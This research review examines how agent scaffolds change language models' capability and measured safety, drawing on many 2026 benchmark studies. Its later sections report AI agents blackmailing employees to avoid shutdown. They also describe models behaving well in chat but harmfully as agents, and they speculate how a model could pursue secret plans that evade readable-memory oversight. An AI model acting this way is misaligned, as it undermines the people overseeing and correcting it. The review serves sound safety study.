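On the three prediction tasks, the optimised scaffold helped most in single attempts. Each cell shows the success rate in one attempt, followed by the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task | 20B, starting scaffold | 20B, optimised scaffold | 120B, starting scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illnesses | 82.1% → 95.8% | 84.7% → 94.8% | 85.1% → 95.8% |
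| Naming criminal charges (LawBench) | 18.9% → 53.0% | 44.0% → 56.0% | 28.0% → 60.0% |
| Predicting chemical ingredients | 6.3% → 28.0% | 9.6% → 32.0% | 16.9% → 35.0% |

On LawBench, the optimised 20B model led the 120B model by 16.05 points at one attempt. The larger model overtook it at 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64, a difference of only four cases out of 100. However, the optimised model was behind at 64 attempts on all three tasks, and scaffolds from two further optimisation runs also fell short of the larger model overall.

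Most of the LawBench gain came from greater reliability. The 49 cases that the 20B model could solve in both scaffolds account for 21 of the 25 points it gained in single attempts. It stopped solving four cases that it had sometimes solved before and started solving seven that it had missed 64 times in a row.

The net gain was only three cases, but the scaffold solved the seven new cases about 66% of the time on average, which added 4.64 points to the single-attempt score. Luck cannot explain a rise to that rate from no successes in 64 attempts. The scaffold may have found labelled examples that closely matched these cases, whereas the starting scaffold drew its examples at random. On the chemistry task, the seven newly solved problems had an average success rate below 3%, so chance could explain many of them.

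The random draws probably also help explain why the starting scaffold caught up. That scaffold gave the model a different selection of examples in each attempt, so its 64 attempts varied a lot. The optimised scaffold searched for the most useful examples every time, which would make its attempts more alike. When Kim and colleagues had the optimised scaffold prepare its memory once instead of afresh for each repetition, its reach fell by another 2 to 3 points on each task.

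The same scaffold reduced reach on three new datasets that were not part of the search. The share of tasks solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the starting scaffold. One cause was a rule that picked a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. It chose a prompt that allowed several answers for a banking dataset where every query has exactly one label. Such a prompt suits criminal cases with several charges.

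### Hard questions

The agents that could search or act compared better with the stronger systems. Across all HotpotQA questions, two optimised scaffolds put the 8B model ahead of the 32B model in single attempts, and one kept it ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised scaffold solved 89.0% of the questions within 128 attempts, while the 120B model with the starting scaffold solved 85.3%, so a scaffold can sometimes make up for a sixfold difference in size.

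The advantage disappeared on the questions HotpotQA labels as hard. Within 128 attempts, the 8B model solved 29 of the 41 questions (70.7%) in its starting scaffold and 29 to 30 (70.7% to 73.2%) in the optimised ones, while the 32B model solved 32 (78.1%). The models differ by only two or three questions, so the evidence for a fixed limit is weaker than the percentages make it look. But all 40 versions from one search stayed below the 32B model at every number of attempts.

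Kim and colleagues then ran a search that put more weight on hard questions. The 8B model's single-attempt success rate on these questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the 32B model's 59.5%. It still solved only 73.2% within 128 attempts. Allowing more searches and model calls did not increase reach either. Across all questions, the average at 128 attempts was 87.2% with the looser limits and 87.8% with the original ones.

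The result was more favourable on hard AppWorld tasks. The starting scaffold solved 82.5% of them within 128 attempts and the optimised scaffolds solved 88.9% to 92.1%, a gain of four to six tasks out of 63. The same model with high reasoning effort also solved 92.1%, so the optimised scaffolds at best matched what the model could do by reasoning longer. They still extended its reach at medium effort, and someone asking only whether an agent is dangerous may not care that longer reasoning could achieve the same result.

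### Why new information can extend reach

One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting scaffold searched once, then again with the original question reworded. It never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the producer was not mentioned. The optimised scaffold used the name it had found in the first search as its second query. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

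This is expansion by the definitions in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. But it is also elicitation in the usual sense, because the 8B model could evidently read the article and answer the question all along, and a badly designed second search was preventing it. A scaffold can therefore block an ability completely, and 128 failures in one scaffold are weak evidence of what a model could do in another.

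Repeating a single search would not have solved the problem, because the second query depends on the result of the first. Zhai and colleagues give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. An agent has to identify the director before it can look up the nationality, unless it already knows or guesses the name.

Information theory explains part of the difference between this and rearranging a prompt. Let Y be the correct answer, C the text available to the model, and M anything a scaffold makes from C alone, such as a summary. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies a standard result called the data processing inequality:

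I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal a name that the original leaves out, however many agents discuss it. If the scaffold fetches a new document D, then I(Y; C, D) is at least as large as I(Y; C). *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes the same point about outside evidence, which adds information whenever it contains something relevant that the agents did not already have.

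The inequality describes what a perfect reasoner could infer, and real models fall well short of that. A 200-digit number determines its prime factors, but a model cannot find them from reading the number alone. A clearer prompt or a program can therefore extend a model's reach even when the model already has every fact it needs. The seven LawBench cases may illustrate this, since both scaffolds drew on the same pool of labelled examples.

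Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a formal argument for letting models run programs. Suppose a solution requires the output of a function that the model can only guess, and the output is m bits long. The model guesses correctly with probability 2^(−m), or about one in a million for 20 bits, while an agent that can run the function gets the output every time. Programs also save space, since a few dozen tokens of Python can check ten million numbers, while a model that wrote out each check would fill its context window long before finishing.

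### Games that need new tools

Kim and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models, ran the search three times per benchmark, and used no tasks that measure dangerous abilities such as hacking or deception. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, though also on harmless tasks.

Their results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, look mostly like greater reliability. They gave each method up to five attempts and let it see the test results. An agent that kept its scaffold and revised its work solved 87.1% of the tasks at least once, averaged over three models. Agents whose scaffold changed between rounds solved 79.0%, and some hard tasks remained unsolved. Scaffolds developed on 45 of the tasks did not improve average performance on 34 others.

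ARC-AGI-3 gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues let agents write their own notes, tools and instructions while playing, with up to 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 completed an average of 6.2 of the 7.3 levels per game, compared with 4.5 in the fixed scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, completed 4.8, compared with 3.5 in the fixed scaffold.

In one game, Terra completed one level out of six in 1,415 actions when it could write notes but not tools. It misjudged the size of the symbols on the screen and could not compare them reliably, so it tried one combination after another. When it could write tools, it wrote one that matched the symbols by their pixels, and it completed all six levels in 256 actions. The picture already contained the necessary information, so the tool extended the agent's reach by making a comparison that the model could not make by eye.

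In another game, however, Terra completed four levels in the fixed scaffold and only one when it could change everything. Wang and colleagues did not measure pass@k on the games, so some of these gains and losses may be luck.

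## Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded when it could write a tool to compare symbols that it could not compare visually. A stronger model might see the symbols correctly and not need the tool, or it might write better tools and gain even more from them.

These possibilities correspond to two general predictions. The absorption prediction is that the benefit of a scaffold fades as models improve, because developers train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. The amplification prediction is that the benefit grows, because complex scaffolds take skill to use.

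### How training absorbed step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting trick, is the clearest case of models absorbing a scaffold. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports that adding "Think step by step" to the prompt raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic questions, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase helped GPT-4 less.

Developers then trained models on many worked solutions. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that recent small models often break a problem into steps without being told to, and that adding the instruction brings no significant improvement. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that such instructions now interfere with models trained for reasoning. The reasoning matters as much as before, but the model now supplies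 it in every answer.

Researchers have tried to do the same with whole scaffolds. *AgentArk* (2026) trains one model on records of debates between several agents, so that it learns to criticise and revise its own answers. *Harness-Zero* (2026) trains a model on work done in a specialised scaffold and then returns it to a generic one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the trained model can beat the original model in the specialised scaffold and recovers over 80% of the behaviours that had appeared only there.

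Training can absorb only skills and habits, however. A model that has learned to search well still needs a search tool.

### Software repairs and larger projects

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten open models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little and the intermediate ones more, but with the strongest it led by only 34.3% to 33.7%.

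The Qwen result could be due to chance. If the two scaffolds had different outcomes on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's comparison, each lead would have a standard error of about 2 points. But Hu and colleagues also collected public results on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell by more, from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Some decline in the leads is unavoidable because a better model leaves fewer failures for a scaffold to fix. Dividing each lead by mini-SWE-agent's failure rate adjusts for this. OpenHands' lead still falls, from 29% of the failures to 16%, but the lead of another scaffold, listed as Tools, barely changes, from 22% to 21%. Guo and colleagues found a similar narrowing in published scores. Scores across scaffolds ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

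The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On GitTaskBench, which has 54 varied tasks that involve working with existing projects, models also benefited only if they had reached a certain level of ability.

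Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. The most useful were helper agents that studied the original program, compared its output with the copy's and reviewed the result. They added 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. General-purpose helpers and context compression lowered both models' scores. On one task, Qwen3.7-Max in the plain scaffold ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, it ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%.

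The researchers had designed the successful helpers for this kind of task, so part of the strategy came from people. Strong models could follow a good strategy when they had one. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models heavily on repair tasks, which would reduce the need for a scaffold on those tasks. If so, both predictions could be right at different times, because a scaffold would help strong models with unfamiliar work until developers trained the next models to do it unaided.

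### Why weak models may gain little

The DeepSeek results suggest that the benefit of a scaffold can peak for models of middling strength. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found a sharper peak on software tasks, using scaffolds that other models had improved. The improvements added 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the larger Qwen3-235B and only 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus already solved many of the tasks with the original scaffold. On a separate benchmark, the weak models often failed to use what the scaffold offered or to follow its instructions.

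A scaffold can also make a weak model worse. *Harness-Zero* tests an arrangement in which a second copy of the model reviews each proposed step and can replace it before the scaffold carries it out. On a chemistry benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher with this arrangement than with an optimised conventional scaffold, while the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 12 points lower. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the steps, and its changes did more harm than good.

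### A pre-registered test on general tasks

Starace (2026) tested the absorption prediction directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He pre-registered the study, publishing his hypotheses and methods before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. He ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team with a planner, an actor and a rater. Each model had three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions.

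He expected leading models to depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds for three Claude models, ordered from least to most capable.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction was right for the easier questions but wrong for the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the team. Scores for the leading models from other companies varied less on Level 2, by 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

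The 28-point gap should be treated with some caution. A fault in Anthropic's service ended many Claude runs early, and the table excludes them. If they count as failures, the Level 2 gaps are 20, 10 and 14 points, and Haiku depends most on the scaffold. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, these two scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the tools mattered more than how the scaffold organised the work. He had also planned to use the models' reasoning modes but switched them off to save money. Those modes might have supplied some of the planning that Opus got from the scaffolds.

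The study is good evidence that a leading model can still depend heavily on its scaffold, but weaker evidence that this dependence grows with capability.

### Scaffolds and models in every combination

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five leading models in each of four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. (A different Li tested whether models know when they need tools.) The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in points out of 100.

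| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.3 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7 | 10.3 | 6.3 |

These figures support neither prediction. On Terminal-Bench 4, which has the hardest tasks, Claude has the largest gap and DeepSeek the smallest, but DeepSeek never scored above 10%, so its scores had little room to vary. On the other two sets, Kimi has the largest gap. The scaffold also affects which model scores higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beats GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30.2 in a minimal scaffold called PI.

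The run records help explain why. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent indefinitely. GPT usually set its own time limits, so it needed less from the scaffold. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats a failing action, and this ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Both models are very capable, but they need help with different things, which a single scale of model strength cannot capture.

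### The smallest models

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each model attempted 18 tasks in each of five scaffolds, and a program scored the files the model produced from 0 to 1. One of the scaffolds was Wang and Huang's own Mingbird, designed for small models.

At every model size, the best and worst scaffolds' scores differed by 0.56 to 0.82, far more than in most studies of leading models. The Mingbird scaffold had the highest average at each size, though its designers also ran the comparison. With the smallest model, it scored 0.66 at first, then 0.50 and 0.43 in repeat runs. Even the 0.43 about equalled the 0.41 that the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored in the best rival scaffold. The 4.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 in that rival, so Mingbird could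 make up for the increase to 1.9 billion parameters but not for the full increase to 4.7 billion.

Much of the benefit came from preventing basic failures. In one run with a rival scaffold, the smallest model made 274 requests for a directory listing, 273 of them identical. The path was wrong, and the error messages eventually filled the context window. Mingbird blocks repeated calls. Switching off one such rule lowered the smallest model's average by 0.41 and left 8 of the 18 tasks without any of the required files.

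Whether scaffolds help larger models less depends on how the benefit is measured. As models get larger, Mingbird's lead over the best rival falls from 0.46 to 0.07, mostly because one rival improves so much. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shows no clear trend, partly because one scaffold fails at almost every model size. Wang and Huang conclude that their data cannot settle the question. Other studies have the same problems, since scaffolds look unimportant both when weak models fail every task and when strong models solve every task.

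The commentary *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) offers weak evidence that stronger coding models need their own scaffolds less. It uses a chart from the company Ramp that compares 13 models in their own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index tended to lose fewer points in the generic scaffold. But the index explained only about 30% of the variation in those losses, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although their index scores are almost the same.

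### Models trained for a particular scaffold

A strong model may also gain more from a scaffold because its developer trained it there. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, offers a possible example. The team behind the benchmark reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. (Correcting grading errors later raised the 78% to 95%, but that was not an effect of the scaffold.)

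Results differed for other Claude models. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, while Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Tuning the 4.5 models can't explain all of the results, since Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points.

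Either way, a fixed scaffold can misrepresent progress. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, so someone who used only that scaffold would have concluded the newer model was less capable.

Training experiments make co-adaptation more plausible. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a method for training models inside existing scaffolds. One model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 from training in Qwen Code, perhaps because it had already adapted to Qwen Code, which its own developer makes. They also cite a study in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. Training can therefore make a model depend on a particular scaffold, as well as make a scaffold unnecessary.

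However, a model does not always do best in its maker's scaffold. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two sets of tasks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex.

### A computation that a same-size model cannot learn

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, identify a theoretical limit on absorption. In their example, the task is to determine whether any route leads from point s to point t in a network of N points joined by one-way links. The model only looks up whether one point links directly to another. The scaffold starts at s, uses these lookups to find the points it links to, then the points those link to, and keeps a list of visited points. This search always gives the right answer after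 at most N² lookups.

Without the scaffold, a student model has to answer from a description of the whole network. The student is a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and its chain of reasoning can only be short, with length proportional to log n for a description of length n. Such a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, the yes-or-no problems that a machine with very little memory could solve by guessing its steps. If the student could always solve the route problem, every problem in NL would also be in TC⁰. Most specialists believe that some problems in NL are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this, so the theorem assumes it.

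The proof has little direct bearing on deployed models. It shows that the student must fail on some networks, but not that it would fail on typical ones. The limit on reasoning is also severe. For 1,000 points, the description takes about a million bits, and log₂ of a million is about 20. The student may be allowed several times that many tokens, but current reasoning models write thousands. The theorem does not apply to a student that can write out the whole search. The scaffold also contains the search method, which a person wrote, so the result does not show that a scaffold can make a model good at choosing plans.

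Gai and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They put Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that generated many solutions to a mathematics problem and combined them in stages. With 85 calls, it solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% in a single attempt. After training on records of the scaffold's work, a model of the same size reached about 36% in a single answer, which recovered roughly 40% of the scaffold's gain. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap completely. In a separate arithmetic task, a small model matched its scaffold once it learned to write nearly all the steps itself.

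This is consistent with *Harness-Zero*'s success, since its trained model still had a generic scaffold and could work over many calls. Models seem to learn good working habits fairly easily, but a long search still needs either a larger model or more written steps.

### What the patterns mean for weak and frontier models

Suppose a threshold lies at 50 on some scale of ability, and three models score 10, 30 and 45 in a simple scaffold. The table gives invented scores for the same models in an elaborate scaffold.

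| How the benefit changes with ability | Weak model | Middle model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fades | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| It grows | 12 | 36 | 55 |
| It peaks in the middle | 14 | 49 | 48 |

If scaffolds help less as models get stronger, weak models gain the most, but they mainly gain abilities that stronger models already have. They would become dangerous only if the threshold were low. A frontier model's score in a simple scaffold would also be close to its best score, although a gain of even 3 points could matter for a model scoring 48.

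If the benefit of scaffolding grows with model strength, better scaffolds do little for old, weak models, but simple tests underestimate frontier models near the threshold, where a mistake matters most. The ProgramBench results suggest that the benefit does grow, and Starace's harder questions provide weaker evidence for this. The kind of work matters because long, unfamiliar tasks are closer than routine repairs to what Ruthenis means by agency.

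If scaffolds help mid-capability models most, models slightly behind the frontier would be more important. Developers often publish the weights of such models and cannot take them back, so a good scaffold could later raise a published model to the level of a frontier model that its developer still controls.

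## Whether a scaffold changes what a model is disposed to do

Better tools and memory can make an agent more capable without making it more disposed to deceive people. But Ruthenis's argument is about dispositions, which developers often test by questioning a model without its scaffold. The answers may be a poor guide to the finished agent if the scaffold changes those dispositions.

A disposition is a pattern of responses to circumstances. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor. Foam wrapping would let it survive the same fall, but the glass would be just as fragile, because the foam changes only its circumstances. A scaffold can similarly change a model's circumstances without changing its dispositions.

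For a language model, the circumstances are the text in its context window. Let π(x) be the probability that the model attempts a certain harmful action when it reads text x. Fixed weights settle π(x) for every possible text. The scaffold H affects how often each text comes up, P_H(x), and the probability e_H(x) that an attempted action goes ahead. The agent's rate of harmful actions per call is then

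Σₓ P_H(x) π(x) e_H(x).

Suppose a model gives away a customer's address in response to 20% of messages that sound urgent and 0.1% of other messages. In a chat product where 1% of messages sound urgent, it gives away the address about 0.3% of the time. In a customer-service agent where 30% of messages sound urgent, the rate is about 6%, although the model responds to each message as it did before.

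In this strict sense, a scaffold never changes a model's dispositions. But customers deal with the whole agent, which has dispositions of its own. If the scaffold adds an instruction to verify callers' identities, the agent may respond differently to the same urgent message. When an agent behaves worse or better than tests of its model suggested, there are therefore three possible explanations:

- A disposition revealed: the model would always have acted this way in such circumstances, but the tests never put it in them.
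- A disposition changed: the agent acts differently in the same outside situation because of an instruction, a check or a memory in the scaffold. (Further training can also change the model itself.)
- A measurement altered: the scaffold changes the question or affects the scoring, so the score moves even if conduct outside the test would not.

Researchers can partly tell whether a harmful tendency comes from the model or the scaffold by changing one part of the scaffold while keeping the outside situation the same. If the harmful action appears in every scaffold that makes it possible, the tendency probably comes from the model. If it disappears when they remove one instruction, that instruction was at least partly responsible.

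### Goals written in ordinary language

An agent's goal may be stored in text files rather than in the model's weights. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this makes "language agents" safer than other kinds of AI. A language agent, as they use the term, combines a language model with files that list beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. The scaffold gives these sentences to the model, which works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires should do next.

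One of their examples is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents all ran on GPT-3.5. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing record of observations, which the model used to plan the resident's day. A resident named Sam Moore woke up wanting to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours to vote for him. Other residents had different aims, even though they ran on the same weights, because each resident's aims were in the text of its backstory and observations.

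Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the block over. Another system learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When keys were later plentiful and chests were few, it kept collecting keys. A language agent could read that it should stack the blocks, or that keys are only useful for opening chests. Its plans would also be readable, so a person or a less capable model could look for dangerous ones and stop them.

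They estimate how much this matters using four probabilities from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, all conditional on AGI arriving. These are the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones, that some systems meet inputs that make them seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures give

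0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

If language agents reduce the first and third figures tenfold and halve the second, the estimated risk falls by a factor of about 200, to about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, it falls by a factor of about 5, to 1.9%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how confident one is that the written goal governs the agent's behavior.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it unlikely that the model has aims of its own and slips them into its plans. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it retains nothing between calls. To pursue a secret plan over many calls, it would have to write the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

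But a very capable agent has to learn from experience, including its own attempts. If developers train these lessons into the weights, the model will probably learn what kind of agent it belongs to. If the scaffold puts them in the prompt instead, the prompt may list the model's most natural ideas and explain why each one failed, which gives the model a strong hint that a loop has called it before. The model also might not need to store a secret plan, since if it formed the plan once, it could form it again whenever it reads a similar prompt.

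This objection has become stronger. Codex gives its model instructions about which folders it may change and when it must ask permission, so the model almost certainly learns that its answers have effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also conceded that language agents might struggle with tasks that require practical know-how or experimentation, which would give developers a reason to invest in reinforcement learning. Developers now train models extensively to act as agents, so some of what determines an agent's behavior is again in the weights, where nobody can simply read it.

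Readable plans also help only if they reflect what the agent will do. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) changed only the instructions that four models received before reasoning about moral dilemmas. When told to think step by step, the models committed to a decision without mentioning any uncertainty in 50–72% of their answers. When told to name the people affected, predict consequences and state what was uncertain, they did so in 1–24%. The written reasoning became more careful, but this does not show that an agent would behave better. Tests of harmful behaviour by agents could not show whether it would, because scores were at their limit with both sets of instructions.

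A readable goal can still be terrible. ChaosGPT, for example, was clearly instructed to destroy humanity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside deliberate misuse in their estimate, so they argue only that an agent is more likely to do what its instructions say.

### The case against questionnaires

One item in the TrustLLM test tells the model that it is a babysitter and can either expose the child to a potentially lethal situation or keep the child safe and entertained. Almost any model trained to be helpful will recognise the good answer. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the model would do.

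Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument concerns propensities, or behavioural dispositions. Inferring an agent's propensities from a questionnaire assumes that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour in a scaffold, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. They focus on the first assumption and give four reasons to doubt it.

An agent receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire. A questionnaire might tell the model that a company will retire its weights tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation might instead find colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about the next day's software update and a folder of deployment files. None of this would be labelled as a moral dilemma, and the agent would have to infer that the update would replace it.

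The agent's outputs would also be different. The questionnaire offers two choices, while the agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless. The agent then sees the results and adjusts, whereas most questionnaires stop after one answer. The scaffold may also prompt it to plan, reason or consult its memory, so it processes the situation differently before it acts.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model predicts from one description of a situation that it would copy itself, and from another description of the same situation that it would not, at least one prediction is wrong. Psychologists similarly argue that a personality test cannot be valid if it gives inconsistent results.

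Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence is less direct. They cite experiments in which tools or structured reasoning made models much better at answering questions, but those results show a gain in ability, which a model could make without becoming less honest. A questionnaire might also predict conduct imperfectly and still be useful, as human personality tests are. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both a questionnaire and realistic work, and check whether their answers predicted their conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that this is still an open empirical question and describe their own evidence as preliminary.

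They make a parallel argument about safety training. Much of this training shows people or other models two short answers to a prompt and rewards the one they prefer. An agent's work looks quite different, so the habits it teaches may not transfer. Training the model inside a scaffold would help, but customers can put it into scaffolds its developer has never seen.

### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in agents

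The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that compare a model with an agent built on it. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried out the same requests when run as agents. They did so without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. Kumar and colleagues found something similar with agents that use a web browser.

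Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model standard safety training based on human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still behaved badly in tasks where it acted as an agent.

The scaffold seems to have revealed a disposition the model already had. The training changed the model's responses to chat-like text but left at least some of its responses to agentic work unchanged. Someone who tested only the chat would have concluded that the training had worked. The result shows that good answers in conversation can come from training that covers only conversation. It doesn't show that scaffolds make well-behaved models bad, because the model was misaligned before anyone retrained it.

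The same review describes experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which agents had harmless instructions but learned that someone planned to shut them down. Models from every leading provider sometimes blackmailed employees to prevent the shutdown, in up to 96% of cases. The situations were simulated, and it is hard to say how often a real agent would face anything like them. It is also unclear how much of the bad behaviour depended on the scaffold and how much on the scenario. A bare model that read the same emails might propose the same blackmail, even though it could not send anything.

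These findings are useful to Ruthenis's critics because, if present agents can show dangerous tendencies that don't appear in conversations with their models, researchers can study those tendencies without waiting for a more powerful system. The findings also mean that a good record in chat is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What Gringras found in 60,112 answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the same models with and without scaffolds, on a scale that few other studies approach. Its main experiment covered six leading models and 60,112 scored answers. It tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with people to please them) and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous). None of the tests measured scheming, sabotage or a tendency to deceive overseers.

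Gringras compared asking a model questions directly with asking them through three scaffolds. In the ReAct loop, the model could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer, and the model could then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model divided the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call, and combined the results in a last call.

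The table shows the share of answers that counted as safe with a direct question, then the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | With critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
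| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The average effects of ReAct and the critic fell within a 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. This is better evidence that they have little effect than a failure to find a difference would be. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software for the experiment, and that software could have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus reduces the fall with map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

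The small ReAct effect is weak evidence about real agents, however. The loop used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs, and none of the tools could affect anything outside the test. The model was mostly still answering exam questions. The experiments on harmful requests gave agents a chance to do something wrong, which may be why the differences there were much larger.

### How map-reduce changed the questions

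The map-reduce result comes partly from a change in the measurement. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and when the model divided a question into parts, it usually left out the possible answers. In a sample of 150 recorded runs, half of the original questions contained marked answer options, but the calls that answered the parts hardly ever received them. The last call received the full question again, along with several answers written without the options.

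To see how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every call and told the model to consider them. Five models each answered 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Together they gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4.

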